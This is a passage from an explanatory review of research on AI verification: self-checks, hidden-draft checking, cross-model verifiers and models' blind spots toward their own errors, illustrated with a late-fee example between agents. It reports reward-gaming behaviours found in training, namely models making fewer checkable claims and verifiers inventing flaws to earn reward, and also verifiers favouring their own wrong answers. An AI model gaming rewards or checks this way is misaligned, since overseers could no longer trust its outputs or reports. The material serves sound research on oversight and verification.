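In the paper's example, a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. Asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

The main experiments used Llama 65B, now an old model, without outside documents. The table shows the percentage of list entries that were right, the percentage of biography facts that an automatic fact-checker confirmed, and F1 for short factual answers. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model gives).

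| Task | No check | Draft visible | Draft hidden | Draft hidden, one prompt per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Wikidata | 17 | 29 | 36 | 32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | 12 | 15 | 21 | 22 |
| Short factual answers (F1) | 39 | 46 | Not tested | 48 |
| Biographies | 55.9 | 60.8 | Not tested | 63.7 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, but asking check questions helped even when the draft was visible. On the biographies, the questions added 4.9 points and hiding the draft added 2.9 more. Hiding the draft accounted for most of the gain only on the category lists. The two list tests had only 56 and 55 questions, so the exact split is uncertain.

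The Wikidata results also give a rough idea of how often the check accepted false claims. The average draft list had 0.59 right entries and 2.95 wrong ones. If revision only removed entries, the check accepted 69% of the right entries and 33% of the wrong ones when the draft was visible, and 64% and 23% when it was hidden. Hiding the draft therefore lowered both rates, but it lowered the rate for wrong entries more.

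The largest improvement on the biographies came from explicitly comparing the answers with the draft. The model first answered the check questions without seeing the draft, then compared each answer with it in a separate prompt and marked any inconsistency. The comparison raised the score from 63.7 to 71.4, about half of the total gain of 15.5 points. Hiding the draft contributed about a fifth. A receiver that works out its own answer but never carefully compares it with the message would miss much of the benefit.

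The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. "Does the contract allow a late fee of 5%?" contains the figure, while "What late fee does the contract allow?" does not. On the category lists, with a separate prompt for each question, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples in which ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

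### How MARCH hides the answer

MARCH, which comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds documents and training. It gives one model three roles, each with its own prompt:

| Role | What it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | The user's question and the retrieved documents | An answer |
| Proposer | The Solver's answer | A question about each important number, with the number the Solver gave |
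| Checker | The Proposer's questions and the same documents | Its own number for each question with supporting evidence, or "Cannot answer" |

The system then compares the two sets of numbers. It checks only numbers, partly because models often misquote them even when the documents contain the right ones.

One of the paper's worked cases concerns an unusual form of parkinsonism on the island of Guadeloupe. The Solver wrote that 78% of patients have a sleep disorder in which people act out their dreams, and the Checker found the same figure in the first document. Suppose the Solver had written 87% instead:

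1. The Proposer would read the answer and ask what percentage of patients have the disorder, recording 87 as the Solver's number.
2. The Checker would receive the question and the documents, but not the 87.
3. It would find the relevant passage and answer 78. In training, the Checker answers several times and the system takes the most common number.
4. The system would find that 87 and 78 differ and mark the whole answer as a failure, even if all the other numbers matched.

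The real case also shows two weaknesses. The Solver wrote that 52 to 59% of patients have hallucinations (in the medical sense), and the Proposer asked for the lower and upper ends of that range. The Checker found 52% in one document and 59% in another, but these figures describe different groups of patients. Both numbers passed because the Proposer had kept the Solver's assumption that they formed a single range. The Proposer also asked no question about the Solver's claim that more than 50% of patients have a tremor, so nothing checked it.

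### Training on agreement

Li and colleagues use the pipeline to train the model. An answer earns a reward of 0 if every number matches and −1 if any differs. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model to earn higher rewards, using what it wrote as both the Solver and the Checker. Nobody supplies the right answers, so the training signal is a kind of self-consistency check. The Solver and the Checker earn the same reward for agreeing on a wrong number as for agreeing on the right one.

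The model can also get a higher reward by making fewer checkable claims. The number of questions per answer gradually fell during training, and fell faster when the Checker was trained too. Telling the Proposer to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B once on 4,721 biomedical questions and once on 9,000 general questions that require combining documents. The table shows scores in percent. The first two rows measure whether answers are faithful to the documents, and the third measures how well the model judges which of two responses is better.

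| Benchmark | Before training | Biomedical training | General training | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth and FaithBench | 55.2 | 74.9 | 75.2 | 73.1 (GLM-4-9B) |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.1 | 85.2 | 80.1 | 86.6 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 29.7 | 52.3 | 51.6 | 51.9 (DeepSeek-R1) |

These are large gains for a small model, though the comparison models are no longer among the strongest. The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one with the highest average score on the test benchmarks.

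In the faithfulness tests, the untrained model also had the documents, so the gains came from training rather than from better information. However, the documents did shape the training, since the Checker took its numbers from them.

Other kinds of training can help too. On three sets of questions that require combining facts, the untrained model answered 19.3% correctly. MARCH raised this to 35.7% or 37.8%, depending on the training data. Ordinary training with a general-purpose reward model, which was not designed to check facts against documents, raised it to 44.7% or 48.7%. Adding MARCH to that training raised it by about 5 more points.

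### The missing comparison

MARCH's experiments do not isolate the effect of hiding the Solver's answer from the Checker. Doing so would require training a second version in which the Checker can read the answer, with everything else the same. The experiments instead vary which roles are trained, how the reward works and which model they start from.

Li and colleagues found that training the Checker as well as the Solver made almost no difference to average faithfulness on general questions, which was 79.55% with only the Solver trained and 79.59% with both. It helped more on the biomedical data and on questions that require combining facts. The Checker could not see the answer in either version, so these comparisons do not measure the effect of hiding it.

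The reward mattered more for faithfulness. When the penalty was proportional to the share of wrong numbers, the average was 69.0% with only the Solver trained and 75.8% with both trained, compared with about 79.6% under the all-or-nothing rule. Using rewards of 1 and 0 instead of 0 and −1 lowered the overall average on the biomedical data from 59.1% to 50.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that penalties give a stronger signal early in training, when fully correct answers are rare. Both pairs of rewards rank answers in the same order, so such a large difference also suggests that the results are sensitive to training details.

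The benchmarks also score the trained model, not the Checker's decisions during the pipeline, so they don't measure how many false numbers the Checker accepts. A receiver would need to know this before relying on such a checker.

### A verifier that reads the proof

A checker can work without seeing the author's answer only if it can produce something to compare with that answer. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may look nothing alike, so a checker has to read the proof. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a separate verifier to do this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

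They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same output tended to call the proof correct, even when an external verifier could easily find flaws. This is as expected from the anchoring argument, but they give no figures. The external verifier was also both trained separately and run in a separate call, so either could explain the difference.

To train the verifier, mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to describe any problems it found and then give a score. Its reward for accuracy was:

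Score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, a verifier could invent flaws in a proof and still earn the full reward by correctly scoring it 0. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented flaws no longer earned the full reward.

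The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The second check therefore made the criticisms more trustworthy without improving decisions about which proofs to accept. The quality ratings also came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the improvement might be smaller under independent ratings.

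The researchers then used the verifier to train the model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own work, and its reward (assuming the right format) was:

Reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

If a proof deserves 0, a model that accurately describes the flaws earns 0.24, while one that rates the proof as perfect earns 0. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore earns the most by fixing its mistakes, but it still earns more by reporting them than by hiding them.

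After this training, a single model wrote and checked the proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians who graded the results found it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

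A model can therefore become good at checking its own proofs without using a different model or hiding the proof. The separate verifier was useful mainly for training the model. No experiment measures how much using a different model or hiding the proof would still help once training is finished.

This training could also reinforce a shared blind spot, a kind of error that the author tends to make and the checker tends to accept. In the last two rounds, automated checks replaced the mathematicians' labels. A proof received full marks if repeated analyses found no flaw that the meta-verifier confirmed. If every analysis missed the same flaw, the verifier would be trained to accept the flawed proof. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment but don't give a rate of agreement.

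### Reviewing in a fresh session

Song's experiment comes closer to testing separation on its own, because it involved no training or retrieved documents. It hid the conversation that produced a text, but not the text. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were inserted into each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, and the table shows how well it found the errors.

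| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The text and the full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | The text, the conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the request | The text and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | Only the text | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

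A review in a fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than a single review in the same session, which was not a statistically significant difference. It did beat a second review in the same session, but those two conditions also differed in the language of the review. Every reviewer missed more than 70% of the errors.

The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over all three alternatives. Song later found that the fresh session had come first in only one of the three runs, and excluded one same-session run because its records could not be verified. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses the data, also finds no significant advantage for the fresh session over the single same-session review. It notes that the fresh-session reviewer saw neither the conversation nor the original request, so the comparison changes two things at once.

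The errors were inserted rather than made by the model, so the reviewer had less reason to defend them. The experiment may understate how much a fresh session helps with the author's own errors. It also doesn't test the effect of hiding the answer, since all four reviewers could read the text.

Hiding too much can make a check worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests on seven benchmarks that varied only what a judge could see. What the judge could see mattered more than which of three judges did the checking, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. When the judge could not see the material the answers had to respect, a system that revised its answers using the judge's feedback did worse than on its first attempt, both at answering questions and at following instructions. It got worse at following instructions with every round of revision. A checker for the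 late fee can do without the bookkeeping agent's figure, but it needs the contract and any instructions on which version applies.

### Errors that survive a blind check

A checker that never sees the author's answer may still repeat the author's errors, because it may have the same documents and knowledge. Suppose a bookkeeping agent sends 100 wrong figures, 60 because it misread a correct document and 40 because it copied a false one. A checker that sees the figures might accept half of the misreadings and all of the copied errors, a false-acceptance rate of 70%. A checker that works from the same documents without seeing the figures might repeat only three of the misreadings, but it would still accept all 40 copied errors, a rate of 43%. Even if it read every document perfectly, its rate would only fall to 40%.

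MARCH has this weakness by design. Its prompts instruct both the Solver and the Checker to rely strictly on the documents, so if a document wrongly gives 87%, both should report 87% even if the model has learned the right figure elsewhere. Becker and colleagues tested the opposite approach, a warning that told agents to check extra information against their own knowledge. This could help agents catch some false documents, but they might also override a true document with a false belief.

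Chain-of-Verification has the opposite problem. Its checker relies on what the model learned in training, so a misconception can produce the same wrong answer in the draft and in the check. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that, without external data, the method may confirm wrong answers for this reason. Hiding the draft would do little against the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, because the model repeated them in all 16 answers with no draft to copy.

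A checker's own mistakes can also make it reject correct messages. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judges that answered a question themselves before assessing another model's answer. They judged better when their own answer was right and worse when it was wrong, because they used the wrong answer as a reference and marked down answers that may have been correct. A receiver that works out its own answer first anchors on that answer instead of the sender's, which helps only if the receiver is likely to be right.

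A receiver can reduce some of this overlap by getting its evidence from a different source. If the bookkeeping agent sends a contract excerpt with the 5% figure, hiding the figure from the checker does not help when the excerpt is outdated or altered. The payments agent should instead fetch the signed contract from its own records and calculate the late fee from it before comparing the result with the message. A checker from another model family might also avoid some of the author's misconceptions, but it would still get the fee wrong if it used the same faulty excerpt.

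## The same error presented as one's own and as another's

A receiver that runs on the same model as the sender can miss the sender's errors for two reasons. Suppose the payments agent writes in its notes that a contract allows a late fee of 5%, when the contract says 2%. The agent may continue from that figure only because it is already part of its own answer, even though it would notice the mistake in someone else's text. This is a failure from context. Or its model may misread the clause every time, so that 5% looks right wherever it appears. This is a failure from shared weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and all its copies share.

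The difference matters because another agent's message comes from outside the receiver, even when the sender is a copy of it. Checking that message should therefore mostly avoid failures caused by context, but not those caused by shared weights.

### One error in two positions

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether a model's failure to correct an error depends on where the error appears. In one condition, the error was the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same text was in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. One example used the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with the wrong answer 3. The model ended its turn without comment when the wrong answer was in its own reply, but explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message.

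The main test covered 14 open models that answered without extended reasoning, at a temperature of 0. It used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems to which GPT-4.1 had added a mistake, and 448 harder maths problems with errors that language models had actually made. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer, averaged over all 14.

| Questions | Error in the model's own output | Error in a user's message | Error in the model's own output, then "Wait" |
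|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui summarises the gap as a "self-correction blind spot":

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own output / accuracy with the error in a user's message)

The school maths averages give a score of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or about 79%. A score of 0% would mean that the position made no difference, and 100% that the model never recovered from an error in its own output. The average score across the 14 models was 64.5%, meaning that accuracy was 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error appeared as the model's own. This is not the share of their own mistakes that models miss, because the experiment inserted the errors.

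Two closed models had smaller but still substantial gaps, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 was right 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own output. It could answer these questions, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

### Why one word helps

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words contains information about the question, so the models must already have had what they needed to correct many of the errors.

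After an error in its own output, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with its reasoning mode off. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning reasoning on instead raised it to 89.4%.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several common chat-training datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on" that signal a correction. In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of the examples were about maths, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new maths.

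However, the two conditions differ in more than whose error it is. When the error is in the model's own output, the model has often just finished an answer and would naturally stop, whereas it has to reply when the error is in a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the conversation. The success of "Wait" fits either explanation, because "Wait" also forces the model to keep writing.

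### Other labels and reasoning models

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, avoided part of this problem by asking the model to audit its reasoning in every condition. Each prompt contained a wrong claim in the model's own reasoning and, in some conditions, an exact copy of the claim as a user's message, a tool's response or a note in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly named the claim and rejected it.

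The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten of them, the most effective label raised the correction rate by a statistically significant 23 to 93 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from the extra copy drawing attention to the claim. In a further test on Qwen2.5 72B, they attributed some of the gain to marking off the claim with brackets or tags that named no role, and the rest to the role label.

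The label also affected how often models flagged the error. On the maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B never flagged it in its own reasoning, but flagged 3% of copies labelled as coming from a tool, 60% of those labelled as coming from a user and 87% of those labelled as coming from memory. GPT-4o flagged the error almost as often under the tool label as under the user label. Some models may therefore scrutinise a subagent's report less when a system delivers it as a tool result than when it delivers it as a user's message.

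The two reasoning models depended less on the label. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B flagged 77% of the errors in its own reasoning, and no label raised that rate significantly. Qwen3-30B flagged 53%, and only the memory label helped. Tsui also found that reasoning models generally had a small or even negative blind spot. One exception was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on reasoning examples, which had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. Current models usually reason before they answer, so failure from context is probably less common than the 64.5% figure suggests. But the closed models in both papers date from 2025 or earlier, and most closed models don't let researchers insert text into their replies, which Tsui's test requires.

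A model can also fail to flag an error without relying on it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 models reached the right answer in 55 to 78% of school maths cases while an inserted error stayed uncorrected in their reasoning. They explicitly corrected the error in less than 6% of cases. An agent like this could send a right conclusion with a wrong intermediate step, and a receiver that reused the step would repeat an error that had not affected the sender's conclusion.

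### Errors that a model makes itself

An inserted error is often one that the receiver would not have made. A copy of the receiver sends errors that the receiver does make, and these are harder for it to correct. Tsui tested this by collecting uncorrected mistakes from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and showing each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases.

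The difference is large even for a single model. Llama 3.1 8B solved 65% of the school maths problems with inserted mistakes when the error came from the user. When the mistakes were its own, it solved 4% of the maths problems in one set and 10% in another. The second set included olympiad problems, but leaving out the hardest sources raised the figure only to 12%.

Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the model had the knowledge to catch. A receiver might still reject some of the other 90% or so, because the test required a right answer, and a receiver could notice that a message is wrong without being able to solve the problem. Some of the successes may also have come from having a second attempt. The result gives little reason to expect that a copy will usually correct a mistake sent to it.

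### Judging wrong answers without knowing the author

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, directly measured how often models accept wrong answers. Six open models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged all six models' wrong answers, including its own, so every acceptance was a mistake. The judging model saw the image, the question and the proposed answer in a fresh context, with no indication of which model had written the answer. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers.

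When the models judged only their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. This could just mean they were lenient. In a separate test, one of them, Phi-4, judged pairs of opposite yes/no answers to the same question and accepted both in 63 of 68 pairs.

Comparing a verifier's acceptance of its own errors with its acceptance of other models' errors removes the effect of general leniency. But a model's errors may also be unusually plausible to everyone. Jin and colleagues separated these effects with a logistic regression, which models the log of the odds of acceptance as a sum:

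Log odds of acceptance = verifier's leniency + plausibility of the author's errors + dataset + own-error effect + adjustments for the question and the answer

Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers and 80% of its own. The odds of acceptance are 1.5 and 4, a ratio of about 2.7. If the other five verifiers also accept this model's wrong answers more readily, by the same odds ratio, then its errors are more convincing, and the regression attributes the difference to the author. If the other verifiers show no such difference, the regression attributes the ratio of 2.7 to the match between author and verifier.

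The table shows the adjusted odds ratio for each verifier. The last column illustrates each ratio as a percentage, assuming a verifier that accepts half of other models' errors.

| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% interval | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 | 76% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 | 84% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 | 70% |
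| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 | 90% |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 | 70% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 | 81% |

All six verifiers were more likely to accept their own errors than others' errors, although nothing in the prompt identified whose errors they were. This effect can't come from a label or from the error's position in the verifier's own output, the causes that Tsui and Chen and colleagues studied.

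### What could explain the extra acceptance

The simplest explanation is that the verifier makes the same mistake as the author. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their original answers, they made the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. A verifier that accepts whatever matches its own reading of the image would accept most of these errors, even if it did not recognise them as its own.

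Jin and colleagues leave other explanations open, including that a model might favour phrasing similar to its own. The prompt asked for concise answers, which leaves less room for style, but even a short diagnosis can be worded in several ways. To help test this explanation, a third model could rewrite all the answers before the verifiers see them. Another useful test would compare how often a model accepts its own wrong answer with how often it accepts the same wrong answer from another model. Equal rates would mean that acceptance depends on what the answer claims rather than on which model wrote it.

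The verifiers could also favour their own answers whether right or wrong. To check this, Jin and colleagues ran a smaller test with 600 right and 600 wrong answers. On average, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the gap was about 10 points. The difference between the two gaps was 7.1 points (interval 2.2 to 12.0). Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that general self-preference is not the whole explanation.

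That evidence is fairly weak. Gemma had a difference of 26 points, while the other five verifiers averaged about 3. In a repeat of the comparison using odds ratios, no single verifier had a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. A verifier that accepts answers it agrees with would also tend to prefer its own, so the test can't separate agreement from favouritism.

A verifier may also be unreliable on the questions it gets wrong, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by having a judge choose between two responses. Where the judge had written the worse response, they replaced it with a similarly poor one from another model. The judges' tendency to choose these replacements too accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. For example, on one set of general instructions,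 Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse responses a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' worse responses. Some self-preference remained, and on the same set it grew with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from about zero for the smallest to 11.9 points at 32 billion parameters.

This affects how to interpret the odds ratios because a verifier's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, while other models' errors also come from questions it got right. The regression adjusts for how lenient each verifier is on each question, which should remove much of the problem. But each question had only about four wrong answers on average, so the adjustment is imprecise and the odds ratios may still be somewhat too high.

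### Asking a narrower question

Jin and colleagues propose a repair called MirageCheck. It uses the same model throughout, but asks it to settle a specific point instead of judging the whole answer. It applies only to answers that the verifier has already accepted:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing the proposed answer. A separate call compares the two answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them.
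2. **Measure.** A fresh call sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what the image shows.
3. **Bind.** Another call receives this record and the two answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the record supports. The system keeps the acceptance only if the choice is the original answer.

In the late-fee case, the proposed answer might be 5% and the new one 2%. The neutral question could be whether the 5% rate applies to all late invoices or only to those more than 60 days overdue. A fresh call would answer that from the contract, with a prompt that doesn't indicate which finding supports which fee.

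MirageCheck lowered the false-acceptance rate considerably, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, with an average of 39.5% in the main comparison and about 45% when calculated from the results for individual models. The true-acceptance rate also fell, from a little over 80% to between 62 and 65%. The ratio of the true-acceptance rate to the false-acceptance rate therefore rose from about 1.15 to between 1.4 and 1.6. If 80% of incoming answers were right, an accepted answer would have about an 82% chance of being right with the ordinary check and 85 or 86% with MirageCheck. This is a small improvement for a method that uses an average of about nine model calls per answer.

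The method also depends on the model giving a different answer in the first step, but the model may repeat its error instead. Jin and colleagues report results only on each model's own answers, so the method may have made the verifiers stricter in general without reducing their extra acceptance of their own errors. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general images.

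### When a copy sends the message

Suppose the payments agent's model makes 100 mistakes about contracts. It could recognise 30 of them, such as a misplaced decimal point, in someone else's text. The other 70 are misreadings that it would repeat. If it catches 10 of the 100 mistakes in its own notes and 25 when a copy sends the same mistakes in a message, its false-acceptance rate falls from 90% to 75%. Even if it caught all 30 recognisable mistakes, the rate would still be 70%.

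Tsui therefore suggests that multi-agent systems may partly solve the problem by turning one model's output into another's input. The benefit depends on how the system delivers the message. If it inserts the copy's text into the receiver's own turn, for instance to let the receiver continue a shared draft, it recreates the condition with the 64.5% blind spot. Attribution can matter too, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

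Instructions given to the receiver can also cancel the benefit. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, models adopted a wrong claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time by default, but one instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed this resistance. A prompt that describes the bookkeeping agent as a reliable source could have a similar effect. Hiding the sender's identity would avoid that but would not help with the 70 shared misreadings, because the verifiers in the medical study favoured their own errors even without knowing who had written them.

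## Models checking answers from their own and other families

If a model tends to accept its own errors, the receiver can ask a different model to check the message. That model might be from the same family as the sender or from another company, and it might be stronger or weaker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of questions.

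Models solved the problems, and a verifier model read each question and answer, reasoned about it, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers grouped the results by whether the verifier was the solver itself, another model from the same family, or a model from a different family. Most of their findings concern the 21 models with training beyond text prediction, which belong to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

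### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues judge a solver and verifier together by their verifier gain:

Verifier gain = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of the solver

If a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers will accept 54 of them. If the verifier also accepts half of the 40 wrong answers, 54 of the 74 accepted answers are right, which is 73%, a gain of 13 points. If it accepts only a quarter of the wrong answers, 54 of 64 are right, which is 84%, a gain of 24 points.

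The gain is also smaller when the solver is already accurate. With a solver that is right 95% of the time, the stricter of these two verifiers would raise accuracy to 98.6%, a gain of 3.6 points.

Verifier gain does not count the right answers that a verifier rejects. Lu and colleagues designed it for systems that keep asking the solver for new answers until the verifier accepts one, so a wrong rejection only leads to another attempt. They tested it on 144 pairs of solver and verifier, with up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a higher predicted gain improved more, and the prediction was better with ten attempts than with three.

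But retrying can improve accuracy much less than predicted if the solver repeats its mistakes. Suppose the solver in the example always gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong. The stricter verifier initially rejects 6 right answers and 30 wrong ones. On later attempts, the solver gets the same 6 right and the same 30 wrong. If the verifier's verdicts vary between attempts, it eventually accepts an answer to every question, and accuracy returns to 60%. A receiver worried about self-consistent errors should therefore consult another source after a rejection instead of asking the same sender to try again.

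### Self-checks, relatives and outsiders

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Lu and colleagues show the averages only in charts, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences. More accurate solvers did not gain more from checking their own answers. Compared with less accurate solvers, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

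Part of this pattern would appear even if family didn't matter. A strong model gains little from checking its own answers because most are already right, whereas the other families it checks include weak solvers with many errors to remove. False-acceptance rates don't depend on how many answers are wrong, but a strong model's errors may be harder for any verifier to spot. Jin and colleagues adjusted for this when they found that models accept their own errors more readily, but Lu and colleagues didn't when they compared the three settings.

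Their analysis of similarity is more informative. For 12 of the models, they converted each solution into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and measured how similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

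The researchers then repeated the analysis with a different measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text. They subtracted each solver's average across all verifiers, which roughly means comparing different verifiers on the same solver's work, so a solver with unusually convincing errors can't explain the result. False acceptance still rose with similarity, with a slope of 0.459 across families and 0.238 within them. The slope for gain was −0.183 across families and close to zero (0.043) within them. This is the paper's best evidence that similarity itself matters, though verifiers that find a text more probable might also be more lenient in general.

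Some of the models labeled as different families are closely related. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba makes both. Their DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model. As a result, half of the 108 cross-family pairs in the similarity analysis consist of two Qwen-based models, so the averages may understate the benefit of a checker with a separate origin.

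### Why a second look adds less for reasoning models

Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, while the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models gained more. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

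Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and can recognise 40 of them. If it answers without checking, a second pass can catch those 40. If it checks as it goes, it fixes those 40 before sending its answers, and a second pass by the same model catches none of the remaining 60. A model from another family might still catch 20 or 30 of the 60, because it recognises different mistakes.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence is limited. A model can write "wait" without checking anything useful. The comparison also covers only four families, and the two that check themselves most are the most accurate, so they have the least room to improve. Comparing Qwen3's self-checks with its reasoning mode on and off would be a better test.

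Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and reason. This training improved accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made both families accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from checking their own work, even though they rejected fewer right answers. Both families got better at verifying other families' answers, and Qwen3 improved more. The same training can therefore make a receiving agent's model better at checking messages from unrelated models but worse at checking those from its own copies.

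### Which claims are easier to check

Verification helped most with Sudoku puzzles, logic problems and two sets of maths questions. It helped less with science, social science, common sense and matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues point out that a completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, since the verifier only has to look for repeated digits. To check the product of two matrices, however, the verifier has to recalculate it, and checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

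Messages between agents also differ in whether they are easier to check than to produce. If a client makes one payment of $9,140 towards forty open invoices, working out which invoices it covers may take many attempts. Once the bookkeeping agent proposes a set, the payments agent only has to check that it adds up to $9,140. But if the message says that a 5% late fee is normal in the client's industry, the payments agent needs to know what late fees are normal there. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, so a receiver shouldn't assume that checking is easier.

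### Stronger senders make more convincing mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied how a verifier's performance depends on the model that wrote the answer. GPT-4o and 14 open models wrote and verified answers to 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Stronger models fail only on harder problems, which could make their errors look harder to detect, so the researchers compared error detection only on problems that every model got wrong at least once.

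Verifiers recognised most right answers regardless of which model wrote them, but they missed far more of the strong models' errors than of the weak models'. On maths, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from Qwen3 32B. Part of that difference may be because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 belong to the same family, but that isn't the only cause, since nearly all the verifiers showed the same general pattern, including those from other families.

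Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. For example, a weak agent might quote a clause that sets the late fee at 2% and then conclude that the fee is 5%. A stronger model is more likely to make one mistake early on and then reason consistently from it, for example by overlooking an amendment and then applying the old clause correctly.

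A check adds much less when the verifier accepts most of a strong sender's errors. Assume for simplicity that the verifier accepts every right answer, along with 32% of a weak sender's errors and 83% of a strong sender's. If the weak sender is right half the time, 76% of its accepted answers are right, a gain of 26 points. If the strong sender is right 80% of the time, 83% of its accepted answers are right, a gain of only 3 points. The strong sender's accepted answers are still more often right, but the receiver is relying almost entirely on the sender's own accuracy.

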